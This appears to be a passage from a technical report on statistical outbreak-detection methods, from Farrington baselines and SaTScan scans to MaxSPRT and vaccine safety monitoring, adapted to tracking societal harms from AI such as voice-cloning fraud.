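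The revised algorithm discounts only weeks more than 2.58 standard deviations above the fitted value, or about 0.5% of ordinary weeks. It uses every week of the five years and models the seasons by dividing the year into ten periods. It always includes the trend, because dropping and restoring it made the results jump from one week to the next. The preferred version also calculates the limit from a negative binomial distribution.

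Two studies measured the effect. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues took 959 real disease series, separated the apparent outbreaks from the rest, moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back, which gave them realistic data with outbreaks at known times. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) tested 21 methods on simulated series, with a target false positive rate of 0.5% for the Farrington algorithms.

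| Test | Measure | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enki and colleagues, adapted real data | False positive rate | 1.63% | 0.76% |
| | Outbreaks detected | 57% | 51% |
| Bédubourg and Le Strat, simulated data | False positive rate | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| | Outbreaks detected | 57% | 43% |

A version of the revision that kept the quasi-Poisson limit had a false positive rate of 0.87% in the first test. (The paper's closing section swaps this figure with the 0.76%.) The revision roughly halved the false alarms in both tests, but it missed more outbreaks. A rate of 1.0% would still mean 104 false alarms a year in the 200-series system, compared with the 52 implied by the target.

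Bédubourg and Le Strat also compared two simple seasonal regressions that differed only in their assumption about the spread of the counts. The false positive rate was 3.3% for the Poisson version, 0.7% for the negative binomial version, and 3.6% for the historical limits method. Bédubourg and Le Strat judged that none of the methods they tested was good enough for reliable monitoring of a large system.

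These results may not carry over to social outcomes. In the test on adapted real data, false positive rates rose substantially as the baseline count grew, and fraud reports or hospital visits can be far more numerous than most infections. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* covers sick leave, which is a closer parallel. In simulations of 50 companies, a model that estimated all the companies' baselines together stayed much closer to its 2.5% target than the revised Farrington algorithm did. Pooling like this could help with AI outcomes that have short records in each country.

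The three-standard-deviation rule also gives too many false alarms when outcomes are rare. Allévius and Höhle found that for monthly counts averaging about seven, the probability of a false alarm was 0.68% instead of the intended 0.135%. For counts a quarter of that size, it was 9.5%. Many series of AI incidents have counts that low, so their alarm limits should be based on a distribution for counts rather than a multiple of the standard deviation.

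### Seasons, persistence and changed definitions

Seasonal patterns are easy to model if they stay the same from year to year, but some shift. In the English and Welsh data, the winter peak of rotavirus moved over the two decades. Trends are a bigger problem. Across the 21 methods that Bédubourg and Le Strat tested, the false positive rate was 2.75 times as high for series with a rising trend as for those without, whereas an annual season raised it by only 6%. This is partly because some of the methods don't allow for trends.

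Counts in neighbouring weeks also tend to be similar even after a model adjusts for season and trend, because a scam campaign or a run of news coverage lasts longer than a week. This *autocorrelation* makes false alarms cluster and leaves the baseline less certain than it would be if the weeks were independent. If each week's deviation has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's, 35 consecutive weeks give about as precise an average as 12 independent weeks would.

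A model can use last week's count to help predict this week's, which removes many of the repeated alarms. But if a new harm persists, its effect soon becomes part of the prediction.

Changes in definitions can shift a series in a single week. In July 2012, New York's database began to screen out certain samples of group A streptococcus, and the count dropped abruptly. Comparing later weeks with the old baseline would have hidden real rises. Total reports of Rocky Mountain spotted fever rose from the summer of 2011, but confirmed, probable and suspected cases did not. The health department handled both problems by monitoring only cases that the changes had not affected.

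A zero can also mean that nobody checked for the outcome. Enki, Noufaily and colleagues treated the zeros before an organism's first appearance as missing data, because laboratories may not have tested for it. The same problem would arise if a police force added a box for AI-generated material to its fraud form. The years of zeros before the change would make any use of the box look like a surge. The baseline would have to start with the new form, or the system could monitor all fraud reports instead.

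### Correcting for late reports

A system can count events by report date or by event date. Report dates give complete counts, but an office that saves up its reports and sends them together creates a false spike. Event dates avoid this, but the latest weeks are always incomplete, and comparing them with a complete baseline hides real rises.

*Nowcasting* means estimating the full count from the part that has arrived. If $F$ is the share of reports that normally arrive within the time elapsed so far, the simplest estimate is

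$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{reports received so far}}{F}$$

*Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* (Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues) gives a typical pattern in which 15% of reports arrive in the same week, 65% by the end of the next week and 85% by the week after. If fraud reports follow this pattern and 15 have arrived for the current week, the estimated total is 100. But when the true total is 100, the standard error of this estimate is about 24, so the latest week alone is a poor basis for an alarm.

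Their solution is to add up the reports received so far for the last few weeks and compare the sum with the number expected by now. With a baseline of 100 a week and a three-week window, the expected number is 15 + 65 + 85 = 165. They calculated the chance of detecting an outbreak that doubles a baseline of ten cases a week. A test that uses only the current week has a 22% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, which would give about 52% over three weeks of separate tests. A test that uses the three-week window has a 96% chance of detecting the outbreak by the third week.

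The correction depends on reporting delays staying stable. If an agency moves its complaint form online and reports start arriving sooner, the nowcast will be too high. Noufaily and colleagues simulated reporting that sped up gradually, with the chance of an outstanding report arriving in a given week rising by 15% a year. For a series with 100 cases a week, the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 1.8%. When reporting slowed by the same proportion, the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, so real rises would be easier to miss. Series with ten or fewer cases a week showed no clear effect, because chance variation was much larger than the error.

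### Moving and frozen baselines

Epidemiologists designed these methods for outbreaks that rise within weeks or months. AI use spreads over years, and harm from it may grow just as slowly. The system's designers then have to choose between a *moving* baseline, which they refit regularly with recent data, and a *frozen* one, which uses only data from before AI use became widespread.

Suppose fraud reports averaged 100 a week through 2022. From 2023, AI-written scams raise that weekly average by ten each year, so it reaches 150 in 2027. The table compares four baselines for 2027, assuming a variance three times the mean and a 0.1% threshold.

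| Baseline | Expected weekly count | Chance of an alarm in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before 2022 | 100 | 28% |
| Average of the previous five years | 120 | 5% |
| Average of the previous year | 140 | 0.4% |
| Previous five years with a linear trend | 150 | 0.1% |

The more closely a moving baseline follows the data, the more of the harm it includes. A trend term prevents many false alarms in disease surveillance, but here it completely hides a gradual 50% rise. Giving less weight to past outbreaks does not help, because no single week stands out. A sudden harm triggers an alarm at first, but if it lasts, it also becomes part of the baseline within a few years.

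Another drawback of a very short moving baseline is that an average of few observations is noisy. At a false alarm rate of about 0.5% a day, *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found an average sensitivity of 87% with a 7-day baseline and 100% with a 28-day one.

Comparing an outcome with a baseline fixed at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, shows its full rise since 2021. But that rise also includes the effects of other changes, such as population growth, new ways of paying and easier complaint forms. The last two years of the baseline cover the pandemic, a shock that moved many series together and needs separate treatment.

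Even slow drift in an outcome's normal level can cause many false alarms. If fraud reports grow by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to AI, they average 116 after five years, and the chance of an alarm in any week is 1.2% instead of 0.1%. If all 200 series drift like this, the system raises about 125 alarms a year instead of ten.

One compromise is to freeze both the level and the trend, extending the growth seen before 2022. This removes steady drift, but any error in the growth rate accumulates. If the estimated annual growth has a standard error of one percentage point, the expected level five years later has a standard error of about 5%. The 95% interval is then about 10% either way, so a harm that adds 8% to the series could not be distinguished from an error in the trend. Adjusting for measured causes, such as population, the number of payments or a new form, narrows the interval. Outcomes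 that AI should not affect (negative controls) can show how much drift remains.

Another option is to leave a gap between the baseline and the present. New York's department refits its baselines every 26 weeks and leaves out the latest 12 weeks, mainly because those data are incomplete. Detecting slow harm from AI would require a gap of years. In the fraud example, a five-year average that ended two years earlier would put the expected count for 2027 at 106 instead of 120. The harm would still become part of the baseline, but later, and using older data would bring back some of the drift.

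It is probably best to run both baselines on different schedules. A moving baseline checked every week can catch sudden rises. A frozen baseline with its trend extended can be checked once a year against annual totals, which means 200 tests a year instead of 10,400. Annual totals also average out most of the weekly noise. For the fraud series, chance variation in a year's total has a standard deviation of 2.4% if the weeks are independent, so the main uncertainty is where the old trend would have led. A gap that appears only against the frozen baseline could come from AI or from any other gradual change, and collecting more weeks of the same data will not distinguish between them.

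## Scan statistics for clusters of unknown place, time and type

A harm can be too small to show up in a national series but still be obvious in the one district or age group it affects. Splitting the series would reveal it, but would also turn the 200 series of the running example into 20,000, each with its own false alarms. A *scan statistic* searches all the subdivisions of a series together and tests only the most unusual one. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed the version that many health departments use, and his free program SaTScan runs it.

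Suppose a country has 100 fraud reports this week, which equals its weekly baseline. One district usually accounts for 2% of reports, so its expected count is 2, but this week it has 8. The national total looks normal because the other districts have 92 reports instead of 98.

### How the scan works

The program first lists candidate *windows*, each a group of neighbouring areas over a run of recent days. It centres a circle on each area in turn and enlarges it step by step, usually until it holds half of all cases. For each circle it tries the last two days, the last three and so on, up to a limit such as 30 days. Every window ends today because the aim is to find clusters that are still active. Allévius and Höhle say a typical application has thousands or hundreds of thousands of windows.

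Each window then gets a score. If a window has $c$ cases and an expected count of $e$, and there are $C$ cases in total, the score is

$$\text{LLR} = c\ln\frac{c}{e} + (C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-e}$$

when $c$ exceeds $e$, and zero otherwise. LLR stands for log likelihood ratio. It measures how much better the data fit a higher rate inside the window than a single rate everywhere. For the district with 8 reports,

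$$8\ln\frac{8}{2} + 92\ln\frac{92}{98} = 11.09 - 5.81 = 5.28$$

The data are therefore about 196 times as probable under the best-fitting higher rate as under a single rate. For this district alone, the chance of 8 or more reports out of 100 is about 0.09%. But among thousands of windows, some will probably look this unusual by luck.

To allow for this, the program takes the highest score from the real data and compares it with the highest scores from artificial data. It generates, say, 999 datasets with no real clusters, scans each one over the same windows and records the highest score each time. The p-value is

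$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of artificial maxima above the real one}}{1 + 999}$$

If 120 of the artificial datasets have a window that scores above 5.28, the p-value is 0.121 and the district's score is not unusual. If only one does, the p-value is 0.002. Every artificial maximum comes from the same search as the real one, so it has had the same number of chances to be high. Comparing the maximums therefore adjusts for all the windows at once, however much they overlap.

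The adjustment covers only the search the analyst specified. Levin-Rector (2024), in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, warns against repeating an analysis with different limits on circle size, because this makes the p-values wrong.

The simplest way to generate the artificial data is to distribute the total number of cases among areas and days in proportion to their expected counts. Another way, the *space-time permutation* method, keeps all the real places and dates but shuffles which date goes with which place. Its expected counts come from each area's past share of cases. In Levin-Rector's example, five census tracts had 2.3% of a city's past cases, so if the city has 100 cases in the current period, their expected count is 2.3.

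Shuffling removes the effects of seasons, national trends and lasting differences between areas, so the analyst does not need a separate baseline model. A news story that doubled fraud reporting everywhere would not create a cluster, but neither would a scam that doubled fraud itself, because each district would keep its usual share of the total and every window would score about zero. This is a serious limitation for AI harms, because a software update can reach all of a product's users on the same day. A district where nothing has changed can also show a cluster if cases fall everywhere else.

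Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, measured the problem by adding simulated outbreaks to real data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When an outbreak affected every postcode, Kulldorff's statistic detected 35% to 40% of outbreaks in emergency visits and 11% to 24% in sales of fever medicine, at one false alarm a month. The ranges reflect different ways of forecasting the expected counts. An *expectation-based* scan, which compares each window only with its own forecast, detected all of the outbreaks in emergency visits and at least 82% of those in medicine sales. Its score is

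$$\text{LLR} = c\ln\frac{c}{e} + e - c$$

The expectation-based scan gives the district with 8 reports a score of 5.09, much the same as before. But if the national total doubles from 100 to 200, the window covering the whole country scores 38.6. In the fever medicine data, Kulldorff's statistic detected smaller outbreaks about 1.2 days sooner than the expectation-based scan. The expectation-based scan also requires estimating a baseline, which again raises all the difficulties of doing so.

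### New York's daily scan of 35 diseases

New York City's health department has run SaTScan every day since 2014. A 2016 paper by Greene, Peterson and colleagues, including Kulldorff, describes the first 20 months. The department runs 38 analyses each morning, one for each of 35 diseases and an extra one for children under five for each of three gut infections. The circles are centred on the city's 2,216 census tracts, and the windows go back up to 30 days for most diseases.

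The department sets its thresholds by *recurrence interval*, the length of monitoring in which chance alone should produce one cluster at least as unusual as the one observed. For a daily analysis it is $1/p$ days, so a p-value of 0.01 gives 100 days. Levin-Rector explains that the usual 5% threshold would give about 18 false signals a year for each disease, which is too many. The department uses a threshold of 100 days and treats clusters with recurrence intervals between 100 days and a year as weak.

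The last column of the table multiplies the 38 analyses by the number of times a year that each should pass the threshold by chance.

| Recurrence interval | Signals a year, all diseases | Nominal number from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 17.8 | 38 |
| 100 days | 27.6 | 139 |
| 30 days | 69.8 | 462 |

Staff thought 28 signals a year was a reasonable number to investigate. One of them was an early warning of the second largest outbreak of community-acquired legionnaires' disease in the United States, which came from a cooling tower. On Friday 17 July 2015, before anyone had noticed an increase, the scan found a cluster of eight cases over eight days in the South Bronx, with a recurrence interval of 500 days. Staff investigating individual cases saw the increase the following Monday, and a nurse at a local hospital or clinic phoned to report it on Tuesday.

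The scan mattered more for shigellosis, a gut infection, because the department does not routinely investigate individual reports of it. In November 2014, a cluster of nine cases in Brooklyn, with a recurrence interval of 333 days, led staff to visit schools and daycare centres to promote handwashing. With a 365-day threshold, this cluster would not have triggered a signal that day. Of the clusters whose recurrence interval reached 365 days, half had passed the 100-day threshold on the same day and the rest one to seven days earlier. The lower threshold therefore produced signals for those clusters about 1.2 days earlier on average, and it added ten signals a year.

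Some signals were real clusters that needed no response. Six men living within 0.35 miles of each other in Manhattan had amebiasis, another gut infection, and their cluster had a recurrence interval of 143 days. None handled food or worked in daycare, so the department took no action. Six members of one Bronx household had caught giardiasis abroad. Their cluster had a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, the highest that 999 shuffles can give and twice that of the legionnaires' cluster.

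Kleinman (2022), in *Clustering under the null*, argues that ordinary clustering may explain many of the excess signals in spatial surveillance. The artificial datasets assume that cases occur independently, but people who live together infect each other. A family outbreak is strong evidence against independence but of little public interest. Levin-Rector's solution is to keep only one case per household for diseases that spread easily at home. A system for AI harms would need a similar rule, such as counting one report per scam campaign or news event.

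Results outside New York have been less encouraging. *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015* simulated ongoing monitoring in ten US states at the 5% threshold and found 39 separate signals. None matched a cluster that health departments had identified by other means. Most involved only a few cases, and only seven passed a 1% threshold. Some could still have been real clusters that health departments missed. New York has an unusually dense population and fast electronic reporting, and Levin-Rector acknowledges that the department's experience is limited to that setting.

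### Why New York had fewer signals than chance predicts

At the 100-day threshold, chance alone should nominally have produced 139 signals a year, yet New York had only 27.6, including the real outbreaks. This is partly because the signals were counted differently. The 139 includes every daily result above the threshold, whereas Greene and colleagues counted a signal as new only if it shared no census tracts with the previous day's top cluster. Each day's scan uses almost the same data as the day before, so a chance cluster can stay above the threshold for, say, ten days, which would add ten to the first figure but only one to the second.

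Rare diseases also lower the total. In one year, 22 of the 35 diseases had fewer than 60 cases each, so on many days there were hardly any cases to form a cluster. Scores based on a few cases can take only a few values, so the p-value falls below 0.01 on fewer than 1% of days. Twenty diseases produced no signals at the 100-day threshold, while Legionnaires' disease accounted for 9.1 of the 27.6, a figure scaled up from only 160 days of monitoring.

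The scan's adjustment covers all the windows for one disease, but false alarms still accumulate across the 35 diseases. According to a SaTScan tutorial, they also accumulate when an analyst scans separately for high and low rates. If New York's 38 analyses were independent and exactly calibrated, at least one would pass the 100-day threshold by chance on 32% of days.

If the 200-series system scanned every series weekly with a threshold of 100 weeks, it would produce about 104 chance results a year, the same number as simple tests at the 1% level, even though each scan covers thousands of places and periods. Reducing this to one a month would require a recurrence interval of about 870 weeks for each series, or a separate correction across the scans, such as control of the false discovery rate. An interval of 870 weeks is close to the longest that 999 shuffles can measure. Longer intervals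 require more shuffles or a curve fitted to the artificial maxima. Allévius and Höhle report that fitting a Gumbel distribution could in some cases give the same power with a tenth of the simulations.

### The dispute over recurrence intervals

A recurrence interval of 100 days means that chance alone would produce an alarm on one day in every 100, on average. The average time to the first false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), equals the recurrence interval only if each day's result is independent of the day before. If chance alarms come in runs of five days, one alarm day in every 100 means one run in every 500 days. Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008) objected that the recurrence interval leaves out important aspects of how a monitoring method performs.

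Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014), in *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, strongly opposed using the scan for ongoing monitoring with SaTScan's usual alarm rules. They argued that the scan's significance level is unrelated to both the recurrence interval and the average run length (ARL), and that the ARL can be infinite.

Correa's doctoral thesis, *Sistemas Prospectivos para Vigilância Espaço-tempo* (2011), contains an earlier version of their argument. Correa simulated 1,000 series of counts with a constant mean of three and scanned each 301 times at the 5% level as new data arrived. SaTScan can adjust a p-value for earlier analyses by comparing today's score with the highest artificial score across several analyses, and Correa tried three versions of this adjustment.

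| Adjustment for earlier analyses | Series with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Last 100 analyses | 13% |
| All earlier analyses | 7% |

With no adjustment, about 5% of the series had an alarm at each analysis, as intended. The recurrence interval was therefore 20 analyses, and the average series should have had 15 alarms. Yet 10% of the series had none, which would be almost impossible if the alarms were independent. If the chance of a first alarm stays roughly constant, these results imply an ARL of about 130 analyses. The recurrence interval here gives the right average number of alarms, but it is six or seven times shorter than the average wait for a first alarm.

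Adjusting for all earlier analyses has the opposite problem. Alarms become harder to raise as monitoring continues, and most p-values end up at or near 1. When Correa extended the simulation to 20,000 observations, only 38% of the series ever raised an alarm, which is why the ARL might be infinite. That would be acceptable if the method kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%. But 38% is far above that, because each threshold is adjusted for past analyses and not for future ones.

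With an adjustment for the last 100 analyses, every one of the longer series eventually raised an alarm. For this version, the thesis calculates the recurrence interval as

$$\text{RI} = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{1/A}}$$

where $A$ is the number of analyses in the adjustment. A p-value of 0.05 with $A = 100$ gives about 1,950 analyses. In the simulations, though, the share of series with an alarm at any one analysis was mostly between 0.1% and 0.4%, or one in 250 to 1,000. The formula treats the 100 analyses as independent, and they are not. The thesis also found no relationship between the time of the first alarm and its recurrence interval. This is weaker evidence, because in a perfectly calibrated system the strength of a false alarm would not depend on when it occurred either.

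Allévius and Höhle summarise the rest of the exchange. Kulldorff and Ken Kleinman replied in 2015 that one of the three simulations gave exactly the expected result and that the objections to the other two were misunderstandings. Correa and colleagues answered that the failure to account for future analyses remained a concern. In 2016 the statistician Toshiro Tango said that both sides were wrong. Tango thought it unrealistic to plan for an indefinite number of future analyses, and pointed out that the ARL ignores where a cluster is. But Tango also objected to Kulldorff's practice of taking the total number of cases as given, because this hides a rise that happens everywhere.

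The unadjusted recurrence interval is useful for planning staff time because it gives the average number of alarm days if the model of ordinary variation is right. It does not give the number of separate alarms those days make up. The simplest way to estimate that number is to run the whole procedure, including the rule for merging repeated alarms, on data in which nothing has changed.

### Setting thresholds from past scores

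Neill's results suggest using real past data to control false alarms, because artificial data can vary far less than real data. Neill ran the scans on the original Allegheny County data, before adding any outbreaks, and counted how often the p-value was below 0.05. For emergency visits, the two Poisson scans had false positive rates of 5% to 7%. For sales of cold medicine, fever medicine and thermometers, the rates across all the scans ranged from 11% to 57%.

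Sales vary much more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Daily sales of cold medicine averaged 2,428 with a standard deviation of 923, compared with 49 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Seasons and days of the week explain some of the difference, but adjusting for them did not bring the false positive rate close to 5%. To get one false alarm a month from the expectation-based scan with a simple 28-day baseline, the p-value threshold for cold medicine had to be $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$ instead of the nominal 0.033, so a recurrence interval calculated from p-values like these would be meaningless.

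Neill recommends dropping the artificial datasets if there is enough historical data. The analyst runs the scan on each past day, records the highest score and sets the alarm threshold so that past scores would have exceeded it only as often as staff can tolerate. With this threshold, the expectation-based scan detected a medium-sized outbreak in cold medicine sales in 4.2 days on average, compared with 6.4 days using p-values from 100 artificial datasets and 6.2 days using 1,000.

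Empirical calibration needs a lot of history, and Neill suggests at least a year. A year of daily scores is enough to estimate the level that chance exceeds once a month, but it gives little information about the level exceeded once in five years. Weekly data give only 52 scores a year. The method also assumes that the past contained no outbreaks and that ordinary variation has stayed the same. The number of incident reports about AI can grow by half in a year, so a threshold based on last year's highest scores could easily be too low. Fraud or hospital records from before 2022 would suit the method better.

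### Scanning a tree of outcomes

Harm from AI may not cluster by place. A contaminated cooling tower makes people nearby ill, but the victims of a chatbot or a voice-cloning scam can live anywhere. They are more likely to share a type of harm, an age group or a product.

A scan can search over types instead of districts. New York does this for salmonella by giving each strain an arbitrary position on an imaginary map, so the scan looks for strains whose share of cases has risen across the city. *Biochemical Phenotypes to Discriminate Microbial Subpopulations and Improve Outbreak Detection* uses the biochemical profiles of bacteria in the same way, and mentions earlier scans over hospital wards and patterns of drug resistance.

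Treating each type as a separate place misses a rise spread thinly over several related types. In 2003 Kulldorff, Fang and Walsh proposed a *tree-based scan statistic*, which works on categories nested inside broader ones. The program scores every branch of the tree, from the narrowest category to the broadest, and compares the highest score with the highest scores from artificial data, as in the spatial scan. The analyst does not have to decide in advance how broad the harm will be.

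Yih, Maro and colleagues (2018) applied a version of the method to vaccine safety, using US insurance claims for 1.9 million people aged 9 to 26 who had received a first dose of human papillomavirus vaccine. They scanned thousands of diagnoses over hundreds of possible time intervals within 56 days of the injection. Only two categories were significant. One was cellulitis, a skin infection and known side effect, two to three days after vaccination. The other was a vague category, "other complications of surgical and medical procedures", and a review of the patients' claims did not suggest a new safety problem. This result alone does not show how many real side effects the method would miss.

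The following tree for AI harms is purely illustrative. It divides reports into 5 broad types of harm, 20 narrower types, 5 age groups within each of those and 10 products within each age group. This makes 1,130 branches if the whole set of reports counts as neither a type nor a branch and 5 further branches group the products by company. Testing each branch separately at the 1% level would give about 11 false alarms a round. Suppose there are 400 reports this quarter, and last year's shares provide the expected counts. One path through the tree might look like this:

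| Branch | Expected | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial harm | 200 | 214 | 0.98 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | 40 | 58 | 4.01 |
| Voice-cloning fraud, aged 65 and over | 12 | 30 | 9.91 |
| The same, with product A | 4 | 11 | 4.19 |

Voice-cloning fraud against older people has the highest score when all products are combined. The broader branches dilute the rise with ordinary cases, and the narrowest one leaves out most of the victims. An investigator would therefore start with the age group instead of product A.

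The order of the levels determines which reports share a branch. If product A caused several kinds of harm to all age groups, its reports would be scattered over many small branches. The analyst could add a branch for each product across all harms, as long as the artificial datasets go through the same enlarged search. Each report should also appear only once at the lowest level, unlike in MIT's tracker, so that a single event cannot raise the counts in two branches.

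Growing use is a problem here too, because a product that gains users faster than the others takes a larger share of reports. Correcting for this requires user numbers by age group, which companies seldom publish. The vaccine study avoided the problem by comparing different periods after the same person's injection. This is harder for AI because few records show when someone started using a product.

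## Sequential tests for accumulating harm reports

A scan statistic corrects for all the places and periods it searches in one analysis, but a monitoring system repeats the analysis every week. If analysts apply an ordinary test at the 5% level to a running total and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. Patra and Jha's figure of 38% was for 100 looks. With unlimited looks a false alarm is certain, because the total will eventually drift more than any fixed number of standard errors from its expected value.

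An ordinary p-value is only accurate if the data are analyzed once, at a time chosen in advance. Clinical trials that need an early analysis therefore schedule it and use stricter thresholds. With one analysis halfway through and one at the end, p-value thresholds of about 0.005 and 0.048 keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Monitoring a product every week for years requires a different kind of test.

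### Wald's test, MaxSPRT and e-values

Suppose a bank introduces an AI phone assistant. At past rates, the customers who use it would file two fraud reports a week, so the expected total after three weeks is six.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) in the 1940s. The analyst first chooses a relative risk $r$ to test for, such as 2 for a doubling. After each report or each week, the analyst calculates how much better a rate $r$ times the baseline predicts the data than the baseline does. For Poisson counts this likelihood ratio is

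$$LR_t = r^{c_t}\, e^{(1-r)\mu_t}$$

where $c_t$ is the number of reports so far and $\mu_t$ is the number expected so far. The test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches $\text{power}/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. It stops and accepts that there is no rise when the ratio falls to $(1-\text{power})/(1-\alpha)$. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, these limits are 16 and 0.21. If the bank has 12 reports after three weeks, the ratio for a doubling is 10.2 and monitoring continues. With 13 reports it is 20.3, which triggers an alarm.

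The result depends heavily on the chosen relative risk. If the true rise is 50% but the analyst tests for a tripling, the likelihood ratio tends to fall over time, and the analyst will usually conclude that nothing has changed.

Vaccine safety systems therefore often use a *maximised* version, MaxSPRT, which tests whichever relative risk fits the data best. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give its statistic as

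$$LLR_t = c_t \ln\frac{c_t}{\mu_t} + \mu_t - c_t$$

when $c_t$ exceeds $\mu_t$, and zero otherwise. This is the score of the expectation-based scan, applied to a running total instead of a window. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a critical value, and ends without one when the expected count reaches a limit $T$ that the analyst set at the start. For $T = 20$, which is ten weeks for the bank, the critical value is 3.63. As with the scan, this value can come from simulated histories with no real change: only 5% of them ever score higher.

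Because $\mu_t$ depends on the number of users, growing use does not trigger an alarm by itself, provided the analyst knows how fast use is growing.

A single report can trigger an alarm if it comes early enough, which for the bank means within about 50 minutes of the launch. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring three to six reports before any alarm. This uses less of the 5% on weak evidence, so the critical value can be lower later on. With a minimum of three reports and $T = 20$, the power to detect a doubling rises from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the average wait falls from about 3.5 to 3.3 weeks.

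Tests based on *e-values* need no end date. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when nothing has changed. Patra and Jha describe it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that something has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has. An *e-process* is an e-value that is updated as data arrive and stays valid whenever the analyst decides to stop. If nothing has changed, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% however long monitoring lasts.

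Wald's ratio is an e-process because the analyst fixes the relative risk before seeing any data. MaxSPRT uses the relative risk that best fits the data, so its ratio is not an e-process. MaxSPRT's critical value of 3.63 is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 38 instead of 20, and for $T = 1{,}000$ the equivalent ratio is 76. An analyst who doesn't know how large a rise to expect can choose several relative risks in advance and average their ratios, which gives another e-process.

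The table shows how many reports would trigger an alarm at the end of the third week, when the bank expects six.

| Test, 5% false alarm rate | Statistic | Alarm when | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test, planned for that week | p-value | below 0.05 | 11 |
| SPRT for a doubling, 80% power | $LR_t$ with $r = 2$ | at least 16 | 13 |
| MaxSPRT, $T = 20$ | $LLR_t$ | at least 3.63 | 14 |
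| e-process | average $LR_t$ for $r$ = 1.5, 2 and 3 | at least 20 | 14 |

The test needs the two or three extra reports because it allows a look every week. The number of extra reports depends on how well the chosen relative risks match the real one and on how long monitoring continues.

All three sequential tests are designed to detect a rate that has been high since monitoring began. If a software update makes the assistant dangerous after a year, the year of normal data counts against an alarm. CUSUM charts and e-detectors address this problem.

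### The record of the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has used sequential tests on weekly health records since the mid-2000s. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of this monitoring. The system covered 9.2 million people a year in eight health care organisations and followed five vaccines, checking each for five to seven outcomes chosen in advance.

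It raised ten alarms, which the vaccine literature calls signals. One was real and led to a change in national vaccination policy. The other nine were false alarms, so the positive predictive value was 10%.

Repeated testing cannot explain most of the nine false alarms. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 tests, which would produce one or two false alarms by chance at a 5% false alarm rate. Besides chance, the causes Yih and colleagues list include imprecise background rates, changes over time in true incidence or in how doctors coded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and miscoded records.

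According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the project's founders met this problem early on, when they tested the method on an older whooping cough vaccine. They expected it to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the data appeared to show the opposite. Recorded seizure rates showed strong trends, probably because the participating organisations had become better at collecting data.

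Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how much a poor baseline matters. Every month for nine months, they tested 93 outcomes that H1N1 flu vaccines should not cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm was false. One design compared rates in vaccinated people with rates from the previous year, and the other compared different periods in the same person's records.

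| Adjustment | False alarm rate, previous year's rates | False alarm rate, same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The *calibration* uses the harmless outcomes to estimate how far results typically stray from no effect, and adds errors of that size to the simulated histories that set MaxSPRT's critical value. With last year's rates as the baseline, this reduced false alarms more than the correction for repeated looks did. The calibration assumes that the harmless outcomes have the same kinds of error as the outcome of interest, and it makes real harms harder to detect. Schuemie and colleagues could not measure that loss in the vaccine data because they had no outcomes with a known effect.

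For AI, a calibration like this would need dozens of outcomes that AI does not affect but that share the same reporting system. A bank could use complaints about lost cards or branch opening hours, for example, but it is unlikely to find 93 such outcomes.

MaxSPRT has also worked well on known risks. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial of the test on six years of records from about eight million insured people. It found the known risks of four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls. Two controls are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

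No comparable count of real and spurious signals exists for more recent years. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 vaccine studies of this kind, found that two thirds looked for signals but did not report following them up with a more rigorous study design.

The best-known recent signal was followed up. On 13 January 2023, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that the Datalink had detected a possible rise in ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked blood vessel) among people aged 65 and over. The possible rise was in the 21 days after vaccination with Pfizer-BioNTech's bivalent COVID-19 vaccine, which targets two variants of the virus. According to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*, the signal weakened over eight weeks and met the alarm criteria only intermittently. *Effectiveness of Bivalent mRNA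 COVID-19 Vaccines in Preventing COVID-19–Related Thromboembolic Events* reports that it lost statistical significance as more data arrived.

The signal was probably false, and the comparison group may have caused it. The Datalink compared stroke rates in the first 21 days after vaccination with rates in days 22 to 42, when vaccinated people seemed to have fewer strokes than unvaccinated people. An unusually low rate in the later period would make a normal rate in the first three weeks look high. *Ischemic stroke after COVID-19 bivalent vaccine administration* notes that the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and a French study found no increased risk in their own data.

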